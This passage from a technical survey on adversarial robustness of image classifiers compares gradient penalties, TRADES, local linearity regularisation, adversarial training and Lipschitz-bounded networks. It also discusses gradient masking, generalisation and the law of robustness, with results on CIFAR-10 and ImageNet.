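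Local linearity regularisation, which Chongli Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares losses instead of gradients. It searches for the perturbation within distance ε at which the first-order expansion is most wrong:

γ(x) = the largest value of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|.

The loss can then rise by at most |∇ℓ(x)·δ| + γ(x) for any allowed δ, and the method penalises both terms. On the staircase with ε = 0.06, the gradient term at x = 0.05 is zero but γ is 5.0, because moving to −0.01 raises the loss from 0.007 to 5.007. For the straight line, the gradient is large but γ is much smaller. Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 with fewer search steps than adversarial training requires.

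TRADES, from Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), replaces the loss with the predicted distribution. It minimises

ℓ(x) + β × the largest value of KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x.

The first term is the ordinary loss on the true label, and the second is essentially the VAT loss. VAT usually takes one power-iteration step in the Euclidean norm, whereas TRADES takes about ten projected gradient steps in the maximum norm. TRADES also lets the training gradient flow through both predictions, while VAT treats p(x) as a constant. The weight β sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and stability of the predictions around them. Standard adversarial training has no such weight, because its only term is the loss on the true label at x′.

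These penalties depend on points a finite distance from the input, but only on those their search finds. On an exact staircase function, where the gradient is zero between jumps, a gradient-based search for the largest γ or the largest divergence would itself get stuck. A random start helps only if it lands beyond a jump.

### The return of gradient penalties on ImageNet

By 2024, most researchers regarded gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the choice of activation function accounted for much of the difference. They minimised

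0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 converts pixel values to the scale on which the network receives them. The norm is not squared, so this is the first-order form of adversarial training, with one and a half times the usual weight on the gradient. They used exact double backpropagation and only unaltered images. The network was a Swin transformer, which has smooth activation functions. The table compares it with a network that they trained on three-step attacks of size 4/255 using a leading recipe. Accuracies are in per cent, under AutoAttack for the three perturbation sizes.

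| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 4/255, using 63% of the computation. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and reducing the loss's weight to 0.6 raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The near-tie at 1/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training with smaller perturbations might have done better there.

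They checked for gradient masking more thoroughly than any of the earlier work. Doubling the number of AutoAttack's gradient steps fooled the network on only another 0.02% of images, and further attacks with different losses fooled it on another 0.08%. A direct 100-step projected gradient attack left 54% accuracy, while the same attack transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59%. If the network's own gradients were misleading, one would expect the transferred attack to lower accuracy more than the direct one.

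#### Smooth activation functions

One experiment isolated the effect of the activation function by replacing the ReLU units in a 50-layer convolutional network with GELU or SiLU units, which are smooth and have a similar shape. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
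|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Training with the penalty failed almost completely with ReLU units, but with smooth units it came within three points of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, which mean that gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work. Etmann found that averaging over a batch smooths out most of these jumps. However, averaging does not restore the part of the gradient that backpropagation omits, and this omission may matter more when the penalty is this strong.

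Finlay and Oberman did train ReLU networks successfully, but they used a finite difference, which responds to kinks within its step. Nobody seems to have tested whether that explains the difference. Even smooth networks collapsed unless training used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and started with a small learning rate.

#### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

The transformer trained with the penalty and the one trained adversarially were almost equally smooth at unaltered validation images. The loss gradient had an average Euclidean length of 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The average spectral norm of the Hessian was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million after ordinary training. The penalty removed nearly all the curvature at these images, although it does not penalise curvature directly.

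The two networks differed more at points further from the clean images. Along the path of an attack, the penalised network's curvature rose sharply compared with the adversarially trained network's, and its gradient and then its loss followed. Its local linearity error, measured at random points within 4/255 of each image, was on average more than twice as large. The remaining gap of 4.5 points in accuracy is therefore consistent with a much milder form of the weakness that the staircase illustrates. Also consistent with this, one further pass through the data with the penalty applied at attacked images instead of clean ones raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy slightly, from 56.12% to 56.49%.

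The explicit penalty avoided a known failure of one-step adversarial training, although the two methods agree to first order. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer on one-step sign attacks with random starts. After 57 passes through the data, it classified 52% of images correctly under that attack but only 9.78% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Training had produced gradient masking, making the one-step attack ineffective without making the network robust. The network trained with the gradient penalty did not collapse this way in 100 passes.

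On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an 18-layer network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images. With adversarial training, it reached 42.05% and 69.81%. The adversarially trained baseline looks weak, since Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 83.67%, though with a different architecture.

### Shaping the direction of the gradient

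In robust networks, a picture of the input gradient tends to resemble the image, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Several methods try to produce robustness by training for this resemblance. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier so that a second network could not tell its transformed loss gradients from real images. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy was 98.1% under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. But the attack follows the gradient that the training reshaped, so this figure alone cannot rule out gradient masking.

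The theory behind the method is also weaker than it may seem. Chan and colleagues rely on a result by Etmann and others, who showed that the first-order distance to the boundary is at most the alignment between image and gradient plus a constant divided by the gradient's length. Because this is only an upper limit, high alignment does not guarantee a large distance, although low alignment can rule one out.

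Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the idea by training the gradients of likely classes' logits to point towards the edges in the image, with no penalty on the gradients' length. The resulting network had 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, well above zero but far below the 51.58% achieved with the gradient-norm penalty. A version that ignored the gradient's signs did not produce a robust network. That network learned a shortcut in which the gradient had the right magnitude at each pixel but flipped sign rapidly from one pixel to the next.

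The measured robustness of a more recent proposal still depends heavily on the choice of attack. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) trains a convolutional network so that the loss gradient at each of its first layers points in the same direction as that layer's input or features. If the alignment is perfect, a perturbation perpendicular to the image has no first-order effect on the loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that all the compared networks classified correctly before the attack. APGD is projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

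| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.42 | 53.17 | 77.86 |
| Projected gradient descent | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 |
| Square | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 |

DeepDefense beats adversarial training by 50 points under projected gradient descent but trails it by almost 9 under the targeted attack. A defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack, so adversarial training is better here. As with distillation, a targeted attack exposed weaknesses that attacks on the true label had mostly missed, which suggests that gradient masking accounts for much of DeepDefense's apparent gain.

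Lin and colleagues also list an AutoAttack accuracy of about 86% for every network, including the undefended one. That cannot be right at the same perturbation size, because AutoAttack includes the targeted attack that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Their measurements give another reason for doubt, since the cosine of the angle between image and gradient was about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images. At 0.54, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image still has 84% of the full gradient's length.

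### Adversarial training in 2026

Researchers still measure other defences against adversarial training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of the most effective ways to train robust networks and use TRADES as a benchmark. They also note that stronger attacks have defeated most alternatives. The best results have come from larger networks and more training data. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, by adversarially training a very large network on both real and generated images.

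Wang and colleagues studied the loss of accuracy on clean images caused by adversarial training. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images closest to the decision boundary, which a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 can push across it. Reducing the training perturbations for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 hardly affected the network's robustness and improved its clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness.

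Their method combines these smaller perturbations with a smoothness condition that resembles local linearity. As an image moves in a straight line towards its adversarial version, the features in each layer should change in proportion to the distance. In practice, they make two altered copies of an image, attack both, and mix the results. The prediction for the mixture should match the predictions for the two unattacked copies, mixed in the same proportions. This condition compares the network's outputs at points a full perturbation apart, unlike a gradient penalty at the training points.

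## Accuracy on new data and the cost of too much smoothness

Researchers first introduced smoothness penalties to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist attacks. The usual argument is that nearby inputs have the same label, new inputs lie near training inputs, and the penalty stops the network's output from changing much between them.

If all three hold, the conclusion follows from the margin argument for Jacobian penalties. If the correct class's logit is g above the next highest at a training image, and this gap changes by at most K per unit of distance, the network correctly classifies every new image of that class within a distance of g/K from the training image.

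### The premises in high dimensions

Images share a label if they are close enough. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that even the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 of the range in at least one colour value, nearly seven times the common attack limit of 8/255. At longer distances, even the nearest training image often has a different label, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, measured pixel by pixel, gets well under half of the CIFAR-10 test images right.

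New inputs may not lie near training inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021, *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*) note that random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, unless there are enormously many of them. With 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, a typical pair is 1.41 apart, and the training point nearest to a new point is about 1.36 away.

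Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. On an m-dimensional surface, halving the distance to the nearest training point takes about 2^m times as much data, or about a thousand times as much for m = 10 and a trillion times as much for m = 40.

The premise about the penalty is also doubtful because of the staircases and narrow spikes described earlier. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit arbitrary labels and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient over the whole data distribution.

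In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the norm of trained networks' Jacobians along ellipses through three MNIST training digits. The norm fell sharply near each digit and rose between them, with a larger rise when the three digits came from different classes. It stayed roughly constant along random ellipses far from the data. These networks had no gradient penalty, so ordinary training already makes a network flatter near its data.

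### Sensitivity and test error across thousands of networks

Novak and colleagues also tested whether less sensitive networks make fewer errors on new images. In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 fully connected networks on cropped CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. They varied the depth from 2 to 65 layers, the width from 1 to 65,536 units, and the activation function, optimiser and other settings. They compared only networks that fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 for CIFAR-10, so that differences in training accuracy could not explain differences in accuracy on new images.

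Their measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities, averaged over the test images. Networks with a larger norm tended to have a higher test error on all the datasets they studied. The number of parameters was a poor predictor of test error, since the most accurate CIFAR-10 network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data.

They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. The norm and the gap between training and test accuracy were both smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with data augmentation than without it, with ReLU units than with a saturating activation function, and with small batches than with the full training set.

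The correlation may partly reflect confidence rather than smoothness, because the softmax flattens the probabilities wherever the network is confident. Suppose two binary classifiers have logit gaps of slope 20 everywhere. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on 90% of test images and 0.5 on the rest, and the other does so on 80%. The average slope of the probability is 0.52 for the first and 1.02 for the second. If each classifier gets half of its uncertain images wrong, their errors are 5% and 10%. Sensitivity and error both double, although the logits are equally steep. Novak and colleagues did find that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. They also found misclassified images where the norm of the probability Jacobian was many orders of magnitude smaller than at correctly classified ones, as expected when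 a network is confidently wrong.

Their study covered only fully connected networks. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the result to convolutional networks and reports that sensitivity predicts the test loss even when measured before training. It also reports that dropout lowers both sensitivity and test loss. In Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, however, dropout improved accuracy but made the logits more sensitive. The two papers measure sensitivity differently, which may explain the disagreement.

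Adding a penalty tests causation more directly, and the results are mixed. Varga and colleagues found clear gains with small training sets, but Hoffman and colleagues found little or no gain with full ones. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) penalises the divergence between predictions for an image and for a noisy, blurred copy. With this method, the accuracy of a 50-layer network rose from 87.63% to 91.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.41% to 69.23% on CIFAR-100. However, the penalty may not explain the whole gain, because the method also includes a term that enlarges the logit gap. The baseline is also weak, since the unprotected CIFAR-10 network of Finlay and colleagues was about 96% accurate.

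### A convergence theorem and its slow rate

Finlay and colleagues prove that a penalty on the Lipschitz constant itself makes the learned function converge as the amount of data grows. Let uₙ be the function that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(u(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Lip(u),

and let u* be the function that minimises the same objective with the expected loss in place of the training average. The theorem assumes that

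- the data have positive density on a smooth m-dimensional surface inside the unit cube;
- the label is a fixed function of the input;
- the loss is Lipschitz and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least some θ > 0.

Then, with high probability,

(θ/2) E‖uₙ(x) − u*(x)‖² ≤ (C/λ) J* (log n / n)^(1/(m+2)),

where J* is the lowest value of the limiting objective and C depends on the surface and the required probability. The rate does not depend on the number of layers, but it depends heavily on m. The table gives the last factor for two sizes of training set.

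| Dimension m | n = 50,000 | n = 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.290 |
| 40 | 0.818 | 0.702 |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

A thousand times as much data reduces the bound by only 14% when m = 40. Finlay and colleagues note that a harder proof would give the exponent 1/m, but this lowers the factor only from 0.495 to 0.430 when m = 10 and n = 50,000.

The limit u* also differs from the true label function. A large λ makes u* flatter than that function, while a small λ weakens the bound through the factor 1/λ. The theorem concerns exact minimisers over all functions, but in practice researchers train networks with penalties on gradients at the training points. Ordinary cross-entropy also violates the theorem's assumptions, although a slightly modified version satisfies them.

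### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the number of parameters rather than the amount of data. Suppose a network with P parameters learns from n examples with d inputs each, and let σ² be the part of the labels' variance that the inputs do not explain. If the mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, the network has fitted some of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant is then, with high probability, at least about

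(ε/σ) √(nd/P),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes roughly nd.

The theorem requires noisy labels, since otherwise a small, smooth network might fit the data perfectly. The weights must not be enormous, and small changes in them must cause only small changes in the function. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that for every function f with Lipschitz constant L,

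Pr(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. With d = 3,072 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 differs from its mean by 0.1 or more with probability below one in two million. With L = 10 the bound is above 1 and has no force. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy the condition, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are randomly +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs, so the probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with P parameters can represent about exp(P) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, P must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/P).

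CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law gives these values:

| Parameters | Smallest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 500,000 | 18 |
| 5 million | 5.5 |
| 50 million | 1.8 |
| 154 million | 1 |

The table shows only the scaling. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) works out explicit constants but does not try to optimise them. With these constants, even under favourable assumptions, the bound in the first row falls from 55 to about 0.05, which nearly any useful classifier exceeds.

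The scaling is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of height yᵢ and radius 1 at each training point on the sphere. The sum of these bumps has a bounded slope, fits any labels and uses n(d + 1) parameters. It outputs zero at almost every new point, because almost all of them lie more than 1 away from every training point. A smooth function can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still be useless on new inputs.

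#### Extensions and limits

Bubeck and Sellke first proved the law for networks with bounded weights, and showed that three-layer networks need this condition. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it for two layers without the condition, up to a logarithmic factor. The assumption that the data satisfy isoperimetry matters more than the condition on the weights. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) obtains a bound proportional to √(n/P), which lacks the factor d.

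A limit on the slope of the logits is less informative for classifiers, because rescaling the logits changes their slope but not the decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, a classifier that fits noisy labels with about n parameters has an average distance of order 1/√d, and reaching a distance of order 1 again takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

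This may help explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Rosca and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the error rises when a network is just large enough to fit its training data but too small to fit them smoothly. The law is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the bumps show that a smooth fit can still fail on new data.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 0.9 and 9 million. They call the comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands, they estimate that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robustly trained networks had at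 the time. With the cited estimate of 40 dimensions, nd is only 560 million, which such networks had already reached.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is smooth. Peter cites results from 2023 in which one kind of model stays sensitive to input perturbations no matter how many parameters it has. The law's conclusion also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

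### How smoothness lowers confidence and accuracy

A classifier's output must change between classes. If a function is 0 at one point and 1 at another, and the points are a distance D apart, its average slope between them is 1/D, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/D. For the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes in Yang and colleagues' measurements, D is 0.21 in the maximum norm, so the constant must be at least 4.8.

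A tighter limit on slope first lowers the network's confidence. Suppose two classes have one training point each, a distance D apart, and the logit gap has a slope of at most K. The best fit within this limit gives the two points logit gaps of KD/2 and −KD/2. The probability of the correct class is then 0.993 for KD = 10, 0.62 for KD = 1 and 0.51 for KD = 0.1. Both points are still classified correctly in all three cases.

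With more data, too much smoothness can also reduce accuracy. Suppose ten examples of class A lie at x = 0, ten more lie at x = 0.2, and one example of class B lies at x = 0.1. With K = 100, the function with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives the class B example a 0.97 probability of being class B. With K = 1, it gives that example a 0.95 probability of being class A. The lowest-loss function classifies all 21 examples correctly only when K is above 36.6. With a smaller K, classifying the class B example correctly would reduce confidence on the other 20 so much that the total loss would be higher.

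The slope limit helps if the odd example is mislabelled, because it corrects the label, but it does harm if the example belongs to a rare class, because it removes that class from the network's predictions. Finlay and colleagues show the correction on synthetic data, where a Lipschitz penalty recovered the correct labels after they had corrupted 10% of them.

Only the product KD matters in these examples, so the right K depends on the scale of the inputs. Multiplying every input by 10 has the same effect as allowing ten times the slope. This explains why raising K and rescaling the data both helped in Rosca and colleagues' experiments on the two moons dataset.

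They raise two other objections to a uniform limit. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, so the limit can make a network insensitive to changes that matter for the task. The right penalty strength also depends on the optimiser. They trained two MNIST classifiers with different learning rates and found the same test accuracy but different smoothness, so one value of λ would restrain the two networks to different degrees.

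A light penalty can still improve accuracy. Finlay and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with penalties on the average gradient norm and on the largest gradient norm in each batch, which they used as a proxy for the Lipschitz constant. The table gives the test error in per cent and the median Euclidean distance at which an attack succeeded.

| Weight on average norm | Weight on largest norm | Test error | Median distance |
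|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.98 | 0.52 |

The lightest penalty more than tripled the attack distance, and the network classified 49 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Heavier penalties increased robustness further but reduced accuracy, as adversarial training does. On CIFAR-100, even a light penalty raised the error from 21.24% to 21.57%.

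### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The margin argument for Jacobian penalties holds only if the Jacobian stays small all the way to the decision boundary, which a penalty at the training points doesn't guarantee. A network whose layers have bounded norms by construction meets this condition everywhere. Khazem's analysis shows that if each logit changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, and the correct logit exceeds the next largest by g, no perturbation shorter than g/(2L) can change the prediction. Unlike a test against known attacks, this guarantee also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet.

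Spectral normalisation provides such a bound, but it can leave much of the permitted slope unused. If ten layers each have norm 1 but scale the relevant directions by only 0.8, the network scales them by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduce this loss by pushing the weight matrices towards orthogonality, so that they preserve length in as many directions as possible. A gradient penalty restricts individual layers much less. On the two moons, Rosca and colleagues found that it hardly restricted the layers' spectral norms.

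The guarantee still lowers accuracy considerably on difficult data. In 2023, Kai Hu and colleagues used ImageNet to train a convolutional network with a built-in bound. It classified about 46% of images correctly, and about 35% with a guarantee that no perturbation of Euclidean length up to 36/255 would change the result. The transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty classified 77.78% of clean images correctly, but its robustness was only tested with attacks and is not guaranteed.

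Transformers are harder to bound because standard self-attention, which lets each part of the input draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so its slope grows with the input's size. In 2025, Laker Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with modified attention and limits on the weight matrices throughout training. A network of 145 million parameters with a Lipschitz bound of 10 correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, they had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With a logit gap of 10, that bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same only if the input moves less than about 10⁻²⁶³. The network's true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller, since multiplying the bounds of successive layers overestimates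 it, but the guarantee depends on the proven bound.
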